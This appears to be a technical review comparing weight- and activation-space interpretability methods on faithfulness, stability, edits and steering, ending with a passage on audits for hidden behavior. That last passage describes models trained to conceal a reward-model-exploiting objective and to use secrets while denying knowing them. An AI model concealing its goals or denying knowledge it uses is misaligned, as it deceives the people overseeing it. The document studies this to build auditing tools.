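Faithfulness tests measure how well a set of parts works together. Explaining a model also requires saying what each part does, and that explanation is more useful if a second training run gives the same parts. VPD was about as interpretable as ordinary transcoders on its inventors' small model, but it did far worse on larger models.

### Intruder detection

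Cao and colleagues ran intruder detection as follows.

1. Collect passages on which the part is active, each 41 tokens long and centered on an active token.
2. Choose four of them at random and add an intruder, a passage taken from a different part.
3. Shuffle the five passages and ask a language model which one doesn't belong.
4. Repeat this ten times for each part, and average over 200 parts per method.

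A judge that guesses is right 20 percent of the time, so a score of 0.20 means the judge can't detect anything the passages have in common. Higher scores are harder to interpret, because a method can score 0.60 either when half its parts are perfectly clear and the rest are at chance or when every part is moderately clear.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the test on their four-layer model, counting a subcomponent as active when its causal importance was high enough. VPD's score rose sharply when they ignored importances below 0.1. With this cutoff, VPD scored about the same as PLTs and CLTs trained layer by layer, and higher than those trained on the model's final predictions.

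The cutoff is defensible, because dropping the low importances raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats. But the cutoff gave VPD an advantage, since the transcoders had no equivalent cutoff and their weak activations may be just as hard to interpret. A fairer comparison would drop weak activations from every method until the loss rose by the same amount.

The transcoders trained on final predictions matched VPD on reconstruction but were less interpretable. The other set was as interpretable as VPD but had worse reconstruction. On this one small model, VPD therefore offered a better combination of the two than either set of transcoders.

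### Results on larger models

Cao and colleagues added two measures because intruder detection misses some problems, such as redundancy. If a decomposition contains a hundred near-copies of every useful part, a random intruder will rarely be a copy of the part under test, so the score stays high. To detect redundancy, they measured the overlap between two parts as the number of distinct tokens that activate both, divided by the number that activate at least one, and averaged this over pairs drawn from 500 parts.

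The other problem is that a part can write something unrelated to what activates it. To test for this, the researchers used an SAE trained on the matrix's output and estimated which SAE latent each part affects most. A judge then compared nine passages for the part with nine for the latent, giving 3 points if the meanings were similar, 2 if it was unsure and 1 if they were different. The meaning-match score is the average rating minus the average for random pairs, so it is 0 at chance and can't exceed 2.

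Each cell gives the intruder score, the overlap and the meaning-match score, in that order.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 / 0.01 / 1.02 | 0.62 / 0.03 / 0.30 | 0.57 / 0.03 / 0.61 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 / 0.00 / 0.94 | 0.29 / 0.10 / 0.27 | 0.60 / 0.05 / 0.64 |
| VPD | 0.37 / 0.01 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.44 / −0.02 | 0.22 / 0.18 / 0.17 |
| VPD with a local error term | 0.43 / 0.00 / 0.45 | 0.25 / 0.14 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.24 / 0.10 |

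VPD was at or near chance on the two larger models. ASPD's advantage over PD Transcoder is much less consistent. ASPD had clearly higher intruder scores on GPT-2 and Gemma, but the two were within the margin of error on Qwen, and their meaning-match scores were too close to separate on any model. PD Transcoder has no loss term that ties its parts to activation features, so such a term doesn't seem necessary for a part's output to match the meaning of what triggers it.

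VPD's two bad scores on Gemma are not independent evidence, because with an overlap of 0.44, an intruder often comes from a part that is active on many of the same tokens. This makes the intruder hard to spot even if both parts have a clear meaning. The overlap score also covers only parts that are active on between 0.005 and 0.1 percent of tokens. Cao and colleagues observed that VPD often learned parts that were active much more often than that, which the score leaves out.

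They also tried the cutoff of 0.1 that had helped VPD on the small model. It raised VPD's intruder score on GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.53, almost the same as PD Transcoder's. The original VPD stayed close to chance on Gemma (0.22) and Qwen (0.26). The version with a local error term scored 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen, above chance but well below ASPD. On Gemma, it also scored higher than PD Transcoder. It is unclear from these results whether better tuning would help VPD further.

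Training parts to be removable may make them harder to interpret. When Cao and colleagues added the random-mask ablation loss to PD Transcoder, its intruder score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. Removing the ablation losses from the modified VPD raised its score by 0.05 on Gemma and 0.03 on Qwen, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.28 on GPT-2. PD Transcoder's scores might have fallen because a model's real mechanisms are harder to label than the parts a transcoder finds, or because the added loss disrupted training, and the intruder scores don't show which.

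A low meaning-match score isn't always a fault either, because a part that turns a city into its country should write something different from what activates it. Cao and colleagues used ASPD to trace one such change in layer 7 of GPT-2, where a component active on names such as NBC and Fox feeds another that is active in general news contexts and affects features for newspapers and tabloids. A judge could reasonably call the start and end of such a path different.

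Intruder detection can fail in other ways. Language models may have parts in their first attention layers that respond to position rather than meaning, and Bushnaq and colleagues found two query subcomponents that tend to be active just after the first token of a text. Their automated labels didn't capture this, and a judge that sees only short excerpts would probably miss it too. They also saw signs that some subcomponents had two unrelated roles, one when the activation pointed along the read direction and one when it pointed the opposite way. Mixing passages from the two roles would lower the intruder score, although separating them by sign might make each role clear.

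### Testing a description by ablation

A description is more convincing if it predicts where removing the part will change the model's output. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, developed a test of this kind for single weights. They applied it to two weight-sparse transformers, whose training forces 98 to 99 percent of the weights to zero, and to two ordinary dense models. For each nonzero weight they tested, the procedure was:

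1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write short Python functions that predict where the weight matters, and try about 100 of them.
3. Set the weight to zero everywhere except where a function returns true. The share of the lost performance that returns is the recovery.
4. Do the reverse, keeping the weight only where the function returns false. The share that returns is called the inverse.

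The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

and a weight passes at 0.75 or more, provided its function returns true on no more than half of all tokens. One weight in a model of Python code mattered only when the current token was "import" or "from". Its recovery was 100 percent and its inverse was 0.

The percentages below are shares of the nonzero weights tested, all from MLP layers. To pass the strictest test, a weight must have a good average over ten further text samples and a score reliably above a baseline for uninterpretable weights.

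| Model | Same text used to write the function | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the share for sparse models as 12 to 31 percent, which doesn't match any column of these results. The strictest figures, about 10 to 15 percent, are the safest because much of the dense models' apparent interpretability disappeared on new text.

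The low dense figures support a premise of parameter decomposition, that the individual weights of an ordinary model are usually the wrong parts to interpret. The sparse figures show that training can produce weights with simpler roles, but they don't help explain an existing dense model. They also measure only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The functions mostly recognize single tokens, so a weight that responds to references to people, for example, would fail even if its role were clear.

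A neuron's individual weights can reveal detail that a description of when it is active leaves out. One neuron in the Python model is active mainly on numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the descriptions of these weights distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

The scoring method would also be useful for comparing VPD with transcoders. Researchers could write a function for each subcomponent or latent, then check whether the function predicts where removing that part changes the output. Unlike intruder detection, this would penalize a coherent label for a part that has no effect.

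### Feature splitting

If a larger dictionary only splits the same features into narrower ones, the number of parts depends on the size the researcher chose. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training VPD with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of their main decomposition. Each run had between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. By contrast, PLTs and CLTs used nearly their whole dictionaries at both 4,000 and 32,000 latents.

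The ablation requirement is a reason to expect this. Suppose one piece of a matrix does the same thing for every animal, and someone splits it into a "cat" copy and a "dog" copy. Full-strength copies would interfere with each other, as the components of the lookup table do. Half-strength copies would both be needed for every animal, so the split would gain nothing. Nothing in a transcoder's loss discourages splitting in this way.

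But this argument doesn't rule out every split. Suppose the original piece responds to the sum of two directions at right angles, one present only for cats and one only for dogs. The matrix can then be written exactly as

u(v_cat + v_dog)ᵀ = u v_catᵀ + u v_dogᵀ

If a component is split into a cat piece and a dog piece, the dog piece is zero on a cat input, so removing it changes nothing. The split therefore passes the ablation test, and VPD's frequency penalty favors it. How far such splitting can go depends on how many separate directions the data use, not on the number of subcomponents available. So if the number of subcomponents used stays flat as more are made available, that is evidence that splitting stops at some point, but not that it stops at the model's own mechanisms. Even the smallest VPD run also had about three times as many subcomponents as it used, so the test mainly shows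 that VPD leaves extra capacity unused.

As a second check, the researchers looked for narrower versions of each part in a larger decomposition. They counted two parts as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In the 4,000-latent PLT, 57.0 percent of latents had more than one match in the 32,000-latent version, compared with 2.7 percent of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run when matched against the largest.

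The PLT figure is good evidence of splitting. The VPD figure is harder to interpret because VPD's directions also vary a lot between runs, so many subcomponents may have had no match. Missing matches probably aren't the whole explanation, since the pattern held for cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7.

Splitting may also vary between transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that splitting doesn't appear in its transcoders by default. They were trained on one MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B, with dictionaries of 32,000 to about one million latents. Over that roughly 32-fold increase in size, the number of latents that reappeared under a second random seed grew only from 9,800 to 22,000. Counting the latents in use would not reveal this slow growth.

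### Repeating the training with another seed

To measure stability, Bushnaq and colleagues took each part from one run, found the most similar part in a run with a different random seed, and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Parts compared | Average similarity of the best match |
|---|---|
| PLT latents, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| CLT latents, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
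| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| PLT latents, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| CLT latents, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD read or write directions before training | 0.13 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents before training | 0.01 |

Transcoders trained in the usual way were the most stable. VPD was slightly more stable than transcoders trained on final predictions, so the training objective seems to matter more here than whether a method decomposes weights or activations. The figure for whole subcomponents looks worse partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. If both similarities are 0.5, the similarity of the whole is 0.25, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those for single directions.

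Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much agreement between seeds matters. A network may have many equally faithful decompositions, so different seeds could find different ones without any of them being wrong. That would weaken the claim that a method has found *the* mechanisms of a model, and researchers couldn't assume that labels from one run apply to the next. Measuring faithfulness separately for each run would help, because disagreement between runs matters less if they all pass the same ablation tests.

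High stability doesn't prove faithfulness, because two runs can agree by describing the same regularity in the data even if the model never uses it. For transcoders, researchers can check what the repeatable latents correspond to.

### Transcoder latents that resemble neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of the repeatable latents are close copies of the MLP's neurons. They compared each latent's encoder and decoder with the input and output weights of every neuron, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They counted a latent as a neuron feature if both its vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 (depending on the analysis) with those of the same neuron.

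In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these latents were a minority of the dictionary but active unusually often. In late layers of Gemma 3 models, they made up 5.9 percent of the dictionary and 57.9 percent of all activations at 1 billion parameters, and 37.1 percent of the dictionary and 82.8 percent of activations at 27 billion. They were rare in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. In a dictionary of 32,000 latents, 9,800 reappeared under a second seed, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In a dictionary of one million, 22,000 reappeared, and 10,500 of those were neuron features.

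The researchers also compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. A Jacobian is the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the latents that copy neurons, and only about 0.05 for all the other latents together. This suggests that most of the match between the transcoder and the layer's local computation comes from the latents that copy neurons, though a similarity of 0.3 is still low and the test covers only small changes.

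Causal evidence from Llama 3.1 8B supports the same conclusion. Removing the contributions of certain neuron features in one layer reduced the model's accuracy on a set of addition problems from 94.3 percent to 30.6 percent.

The finding makes the two programs more similar, because a neuron feature reads and writes almost the same directions as a piece of the model's weights. It also provides a baseline that the intruder comparisons lacked. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction to their output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although the MLP's output was less accurate. The neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents when the test used only their strongest activations, but clearly harder when it covered the whole range. VPD's cutoff had a similar effect, so any claim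 that one type of part is more interpretable should state which activations it covers.

Neurons can't replace transcoders for every job. For a set of 1,500 two-word phrases, the latent that best detected a phrase was also most active on it in 75.6 percent of cases, but this was true of almost no neurons. In one example, Gemma 3 4B represented "red" with three neurons that each had other meanings, and transcoder latents that combined a few neurons represented "red" more cleanly. It is uncertain whether the model itself uses such combinations.

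The share of neuron features also depends on how the transcoder is initialized. In one TopK transcoder, many of the other latents stayed close to their random starting directions. Starting the encoders at neuron directions instead raised the share of latents whose encoders had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron from 11 to 92 percent, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from latents that training barely changes.

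### Attention parts that span several heads

Attention heads are convenient units, but one behavior may depend on several of them. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed each attention matrix for all six heads of a layer together, so one subcomponent can affect every head. This lets them split a head's attention score between tokens t and s into contributions from pairs of query and key subcomponents:

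score(t, s) = Σ (V_cᵀx_t)(U_cᵀ R U_d)(V_dᵀx_s)

Here c is a query subcomponent, d is a key subcomponent, and the matrix R accounts for the distance between the tokens. Each U is the part of the write direction that belongs to the given head.

In the second of the model's four layers, one such pair drives attention to recent tokens. Both subcomponents are active on more than 96 percent of tokens. They have the most weight in the head that attends most to the previous token, but they also have substantial weight in other heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect.

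A more selective pair connects verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", mostly in one head and less in another. It sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. If these errors come from the model itself, they count in favor of the method, because a faithful account should include the model's mistakes.

These results show that several heads respond to the same direction, but not that they carry out a single computation. VPD allows a subcomponent to span several heads, and its importance penalty favors one shared subcomponent over a separate one for each head. Removing the shared subcomponent then affects all those heads at once, even if they do unrelated work afterward. The researchers found weak evidence that the heads read mostly different information from the tokens they attend to. Removing the subcomponent from one head at a time and measuring the effect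 on the final predictions would help show whether the heads depend on one another.

Activation-space methods for attention also exist. An SAE trained on an attention layer's output can describe that output, but it doesn't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. Bushnaq and colleagues think earlier activation-based attempts to decompose computations spread across heads are unsatisfactory, but their comparison with transcoders covers only MLPs.

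The Qwen-3-8B matrix that Cao and colleagues tested is an attention output matrix, and VPD did far worse on it than ASPD and PD Transcoder. But an output matrix only determines what the heads write back. They didn't test the query and key matrices, which are responsible for the behaviors that Bushnaq and colleagues traced across heads.

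## Testing edits and steering

If researchers understand what a part of a model does, they should be able to change it and predict how the model's behavior will change. An edit changes the weights, while steering changes the activations as the model runs. A useful test of either has four steps.

1. Choose one behavior and decide what the model should do instead.
2. Measure success on examples that played no role in designing or tuning the change.
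3. Measure side effects on closely related text and on ordinary text.
4. Repeat the test with the cheapest ordinary method, and compare the methods at equal success, since a stronger change usually has larger side effects too.

The ordinary methods are prompting, fine-tuning and a difference-of-means vector. A common form of fine-tuning is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix as it is and trains a low-rank matrix to add to it. A difference-of-means vector is

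s = (average activation on text with a concept) − (average activation on text without it)

and one steers by adding a multiple of s to the activations.

A successful edit or steering vector does not always support the decomposition behind it. A steering vector that works shows that one direction influences behavior, but someone might have found that direction without decomposing anything. An edit tests a decomposition when the decomposition predicts something more specific, such as which inputs the edit will not affect or what will happen if two parts swap outputs.

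### The emoticon edit

Bushnaq and colleagues edited their four-layer model so that it would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after the opening character. Simply making "o" more likely after every colon would have damaged other text, so the edit had to use the model's own recognition of emoticons. The researchers picked one of the model's six emoticon subcomponents, all in the third layer's W_out, kept its read direction V and replaced its write direction U:

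W′ = W − (U + αû)Vᵀ

The edit changes the write direction to −αû, where û is a vector of length 1 in the direction that raises the score of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's activation, Vᵀx, is negative on emoticons. For example, if Vᵀx = −2 and α = 3, the edited subcomponent writes (−3)(−2)û = 6û. If Vᵀx is close to zero, the edit has almost no effect.

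The researchers measured success as the average probability of "o" on tokens where the subcomponent is active. They used two measures of side effects, both based on the KL divergence between the original and the edited model's predictions:

- the divergence on the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after one where the subcomponent is causally important
- the divergence on all tokens, sampled from the whole dataset, where it is not causally important

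To compare with the manual edit, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix with either 10 or 947 examples. Training rewarded the adapters for predicting "o" in the right place and penalized changes to the other predictions in each example. With 10 examples, the adapters had a better trade-off than the manual edit on nearby tokens but a worse one on the whole dataset. With 947 examples, the adapters had a better trade-off on both.

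The manual edit therefore has an advantage only when examples are scarce. Even that advantage is hard to judge, because the adapters were trained on examples found with the decomposition, each a passage around a token where the subcomponent is causally important. Someone without VPD would have to find emoticons another way, though a simple text search would probably turn up a thousand. Success was also measured only on tokens chosen this way, so if some emoticons depend on the other five subcomponents, the edit could fail on them without lowering its score. Testing the edit on an independently collected list of emoticons would show whether it does.

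Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked. They chose it because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. But this was the first editing technique they tried, and they expect others could do better. The model's last layer also processes whatever the edit writes, so writing in a direction that this layer mostly ignores might have fewer side effects.

The comparison did not include an activation-space method, although one could make almost the same edit in a transcoder by finding a latent that is active on emoticons and replacing its decoder vector with a multiple of û. So the result shows that a VPD subcomponent can be used to edit the model, but not that it works better than a latent.

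### Fine-tuning by resizing subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest combining manual editing with LoRA by training adapters whose read or write directions must match those of chosen subcomponents. A more restricted version fixes both directions and trains only the size of a few subcomponents, so the model can strengthen, weaken or reverse what it already does but can't learn anything new.

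One of VPD's developers tried this on the same model, aiming to destroy its ability to predict German while preserving its English. The first attempt resized 16 subcomponents that seemed specific to German, but most of their labels concerned foreign languages in general, and the fine-tuned model usually did badly on French, Spanish and Italian too. The developer then resized only the one subcomponent whose label mentioned German and no other language, so there was a single number to train. In the better of two solutions, training reversed the subcomponent's sign. About four tokens of German text were enough to raise the German loss to the level of random guessing, while the English loss rose by less than 0.1 nats. LoRA adapters needed 32 tokens.

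This comparison of tokens favors the subcomponent, since the decomposition and its labels had already used German text. The side effects on other languages are more informative. Because of a mistake, the training objective protected only English. The LoRA adapters badly damaged French, Spanish and Italian, while the single-number edit left French and Spanish almost unchanged. An adapter restricted to the matrix that contains the subcomponent still damaged all three languages, so knowing which matrix to change was not enough to prevent the damage.

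Here the edit does test the decomposition, because the label implied that the edit would leave other languages intact. That prediction failed for Italian, apparently because the subcomponent responds to Italian as well as German. The failure is useful too, because it exposed an error in the label.

Again, the comparison did not include an SAE. A fixed steering vector would be a poor substitute because it changes the activations whether or not the text is German. A closer match would be to find an SAE latent for German and train a single multiplier for its activation, which would also have no effect on text where the latent is inactive.

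### Erasing and swapping memorized completions

Editing one behavior may not require decomposing the whole model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the mechanisms the model uses on a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less compute.

Running parameter decomposition on only the chosen inputs, the obvious way to do this, produces parts that are unsafe to edit. Suppose a layer copies a vector with two entries, and the target inputs all lie along (1, 0). A subcomponent that reads the direction (1, 5) and writes (1, 0) gives the right output on all of them. But on the input (0, 1) it writes (5, 0), so deleting it from the weights would change the layer's output on that input from (0, 1) to (−5, 1).

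Targeted parameter decomposition (tPD) avoids this by training on two streams of text.

- On target text, the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's predictions while an adversary removes unneeded subcomponents and any amount of the remainder Δ.
- On ordinary text, Δ stays in place at full size, and unneeded subcomponents shrink by random amounts.

The penalty on causal importance applies to both streams. In the example, Δ turns (0, 1) into (−5, 1). The subcomponent corrects this only at full size, so shrinking it makes the output wrong, but marking it as important on ordinary text increases the penalty. Training therefore favors a subcomponent that reads (1, 0) and so has no effect on (0, 1).

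Vigouroux and Sharkey applied tPD to a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. Their target text was two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". tPD produced 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered for only one prompt. Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion but barely changed predictions on other text (KL divergence below 0.01). When they decomposed the model using only the two prompts, removing any subcomponent had heavy side effects.

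They also tried to make the model confuse the two libraries. They chose two subcomponents of the same matrix, one for each prompt, and swapped their write directions but kept their read directions. They also rescaled the write directions to account for the subcomponents' different activations. If the numpy subcomponent has an activation of 2 on its prompt and the pandas subcomponent has an activation of 4 on its own, the pandas write direction must double in size when it moves to the numpy subcomponent. After the swap, the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", even inside ordinary code. Most other predictions changed by less than 0.1 nats, including predictions of "np" and "pd" in unrelated contexts. The researchers tried only two pairs, one in an attention value matrix and one in an MLP output matrix.

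The swap is better evidence for a decomposition than the emoticon edit, because training rewards subcomponents for being safe to remove but not for working after someone rewires them. Vigouroux and Sharkey concede that short memorized sequences are an easy target and that editing knowledge about the world would probably take more work. They also compared tPD only with the decomposition that used just the two prompts, so it is unknown whether LoRA or an established knowledge-editing method could make the same swap as precisely.

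Their broader example, code in the web-styling language CSS, shows what a larger edit would involve. In the four-layer VPD model, tPD found 1,638 subcomponents for CSS. A model made only of these stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6 nats, but diverged by at least 2 nats on every other language. Removing all of them would damage more than CSS, because many are also active on other text. The researchers therefore made a shortlist of subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely on other text. One is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents one at a time made predictions on CSS worse and left other languages unchanged, but it did not come close to erasing the model's whole ability to write CSS.

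Erasure can also fail because of redundancy. If two mechanisms do the same job, the penalty on causal importance makes it more likely that one of them is left in Δ, where it would be missed. Vigouroux and Sharkey checked for this by removing the same subcomponent from the full model and from the decomposed circuit. If the removal harms only the circuit, something outside the circuit must be compensating in the full model. They saw no clear sign of this for numpy and pandas, but found preliminary evidence of it for CSS. Someone using the method to remove dangerous knowledge could therefore leave a working copy behind.

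### How precise edits are in larger models

Cao and colleagues ran the same editing test on ASPD, PD Transcoder and VPD, using one matrix in each of three models.

1. Train an SAE on the matrix's output and choose one or more of its latents as targets.
2. Estimate how strongly each component affects each target, and select between 1 and 50 of the top components per target.
3. Subtract these components from the weight matrix and run the model on a million tokens.
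4. On the tokens where a target was active, measure how much every SAE latent changed.

The localization score is

localization = change in the targets / (change in the targets + change in all other latents)

The researchers also divide this score by the score for deleting the same number of random components, because larger components make stronger edits, which can affect the localization score. A ratio of 1 means the chosen components did no better than random ones. Each cell gives the ratio, with the localization score in parentheses.

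| Method | Targets | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | One | 3.1 (0.040) | 2.7 (0.013) | 6.7 (0.053) |
| PD Transcoder | One | 3.0 (0.049) | 4.3 (0.012) | 2.5 (0.050) |
| VPD | One | 0.9 (0.017) | 0.5 (0.004) | 0.9 (0.020) |
| ASPD | Sets of 1 to 50 | 2.8 (0.022) | 1.8 (0.008) | 11.1 (0.044) |
| PD Transcoder | Sets of 1 to 50 | 2.4 (0.027) | 4.0 (0.008) | 2.0 (0.039) |
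| VPD | Sets of 1 to 50 | 0.9 (0.015) | 0.4 (0.004) | 0.8 (0.017) |

On Qwen, ASPD and PD Transcoder have almost the same localization score for one target, 0.053 and 0.050. ASPD's ratio of localization score to random baseline is much higher, mostly because its baseline is lower. Dividing each score by its ratio gives a baseline of about 0.008 for ASPD and 0.020 for PD Transcoder. On Gemma, PD Transcoder has the higher ratio, and the localization scores are again nearly equal. Localization matters more than the ratio for someone who wants a precise edit, and neither method consistently leads on it.

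Both did better than VPD, whose deletions were no more precise than random ones. Adding a local error term to VPD didn't fix this, since the ratio never rose above 1.1. The doubts about how well VPD was tuned for these models apply here too.

Even the best edits were not very precise. A score of 0.053 means that about 95 percent of the measured change fell on latents the edit was not supposed to affect. As a rough comparison, the SAE has about 32 active latents per token, so a change spread evenly over them would put about 3 percent on a single target.

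The SAE's latents define the test's targets and side effects, and its encoder helps determine which components to delete. The test therefore measures success with an activation-space method. As described earlier, such a method counts changes that have no effect on later layers, so a deletion could score well without affecting the model's predictions.

The test also omits side effects on tokens where no target is active. This gap is serious because deleting a component changes the weight matrix for every token. It matters most for ASPD and PD Transcoder, since subtracting one of their components can break a layer on inputs where that component was inactive, as in the earlier example of the layer y = x. Measuring the rise in next-token loss over all tokens would detect this damage, which the localization score does not measure.

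Ablation training, which is meant to make components safe to remove, had opposite effects on the two kinds of method. Dropping the ablation losses from the version of VPD with a local error term cut its localization score on Qwen from 0.021 to 0.001 for one target, and also lowered its scores on the other two models. But when Cao and colleagues added random-mask ablation to PD Transcoder, its score on Qwen fell from 0.050 to 0.018. Ablation training may therefore help VPD's edits, but it doesn't automatically make another method easier to edit.

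### Steering against simple baselines

Activation-space methods have faced stronger baselines in steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared them with prompting and fine-tuning on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an instruction. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

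3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer that keeps mentioning the bridge but ignores the instruction therefore earns nothing.

Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference-of-means vectors, both at steering and at detecting whether a concept was present. The only activation-based method competitive with prompting and fine-tuning was one that Wu and colleagues had designed themselves, which learns a single direction from labeled examples. The supervised methods used 144 examples per concept, which cost less than a cent in total to generate (under $0.00006 each). That low cost weakens a common argument for SAEs, that they find useful directions without labeled data.

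AxBench took its concepts from the labels of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. But a label can correctly describe when a latent is active and still be wrong about how the latent affects the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs would have scored much higher with better labels. They matched latents to tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. On Gemma-2-9B, these latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline for several of the forums, but not as well as prompting. Randomly chosen latents with their original labels did about as badly as in AxBench.

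The test conditions differed from AxBench's. The tags were simpler than the original labels, and prompting improved with them too. The LoRA score came from the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. Most importantly, they searched a large dictionary for the latents that best matched a tag. Their results show that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for a concept chosen in advance. The latents nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model.

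The steering formula shows how little of an SAE this kind of test uses. Jørgensen and Hansen set one latent to a fixed value α, rebuild the activation from all the latents and add back the SAE's reconstruction error. Everything except the chosen latent cancels out, which leaves

x′ = x + (α − f_c(x)) d_c

where f_c(x) is the latent's original activation and d_c is its decoder direction. On a token where the latent was inactive, this just adds the vector αd_c. A steering benchmark therefore tests individual directions and their labels. An SAE could supply an excellent direction for baseball while misdescribing the rest of the layer, and its score would be the same.

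A difference-of-means vector can be improved on as a baseline. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) points out that averages of activations pick up unrelated concepts and noise, and that a few tokens can dominate them. Its method gives more weight to examples that matter for the concept, which it estimates partly from the curvature of the model's loss. The paper reports better results than existing methods of this type at reducing toxicity, introducing concepts and making answers more truthful, while largely preserving the model's general abilities. An SAE that narrowly beat a plain difference-of-means vector might lose to a method like this.

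The main experiments on VPD and ASPD did not include AxBench. VPD's four-layer model couldn't be tested on it, because the model was trained only to continue text and does not follow instructions. ASPD would be easier to test, since it has already been used to decompose a matrix of Gemma-2-2B. Researchers could decompose the instruction-tuned version, choose components by their labels, amplify them and score the answers the same way as for SAEs.

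### Changing weights without decomposing them

It is also possible to steer a model through its weights without dividing them into parts. Fierro and Roger (2026) propose an approach of this kind in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, which Cao and colleagues mention among methods for changing specific behaviors but do not test. The difference between steering activations and changing weights is easiest to see in one layer:

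activation steering: y = Wx + αs

rank-one weight change: y = Wx + αu(vᵀx)

Activation steering adds the same vector on every token, while the effect of the weight change depends on how much of the direction v is in the input. The emoticon edit had to depend on the input, because a constant push toward "o" would also have affected ordinary words.

The distinction isn't absolute, however. Adding s on every token is equivalent to changing the layer's constant term, which is a parameter. Activation steering can also depend on the input, for example by adding s only when a classifier detects the concept. If weight steering beat constant activation steering, that might only be because its effect varied with the input. Showing that changing weights is better in itself would require comparing it with an activation method that has the same flexibility. Even a clear win would show only where to intervene,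 not whether VPD or any other decomposition had found the model's mechanisms.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) combine the two spaces in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. According to Cao and colleagues, the method uses directions from existing SAEs to guide changes to the weights, but doesn't explain the mechanisms those weights implement. That may be enough for someone who wants to erase a concept. Repeating the erasure with a difference-of-means direction instead of the SAE's would test whether the SAE contributes anything. Adding VPD subcomponents as a third way to choose the weights would directly compare weight-space and activation-space interpretability, if all three edits were equally large and the researchers measured side effects on the model's predictions.

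## Testing on audits for hidden behavior

An edit starts from a behavior that someone has already chosen. In an audit, nobody tells the investigator what to look for. One team trains a model to keep a secret or pursue a concealed objective, and another team, or an AI agent, has to discover it. Since the first team knows the answer, researchers can score an auditing tool by its gain:

gain = success rate with the tool − success rate from talking to the model alone

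Without the subtraction, a tool would get credit for behaviors that anyone could notice in conversation.

Marks and colleagues ran an audit of this kind in March 2025, with people as the auditors. Their model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models (models that score answers during training) and to conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this objective. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rules withheld the model as it was before fine-tuning. That excluded any method that compares the weights before and after. People who know the answer can't repeat the audit, so later studies mostly use language models as auditors.

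### Secrets a model uses but denies knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secret-keeping model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. The first gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The second gives advice suited to a woman (or to a man) while denying that it knows the user's gender. The third obeys but never reveals an instruction encoded in Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of characters. The auditor is a smaller language model that sees one exchange and the output of one tool, then guesses the secret.

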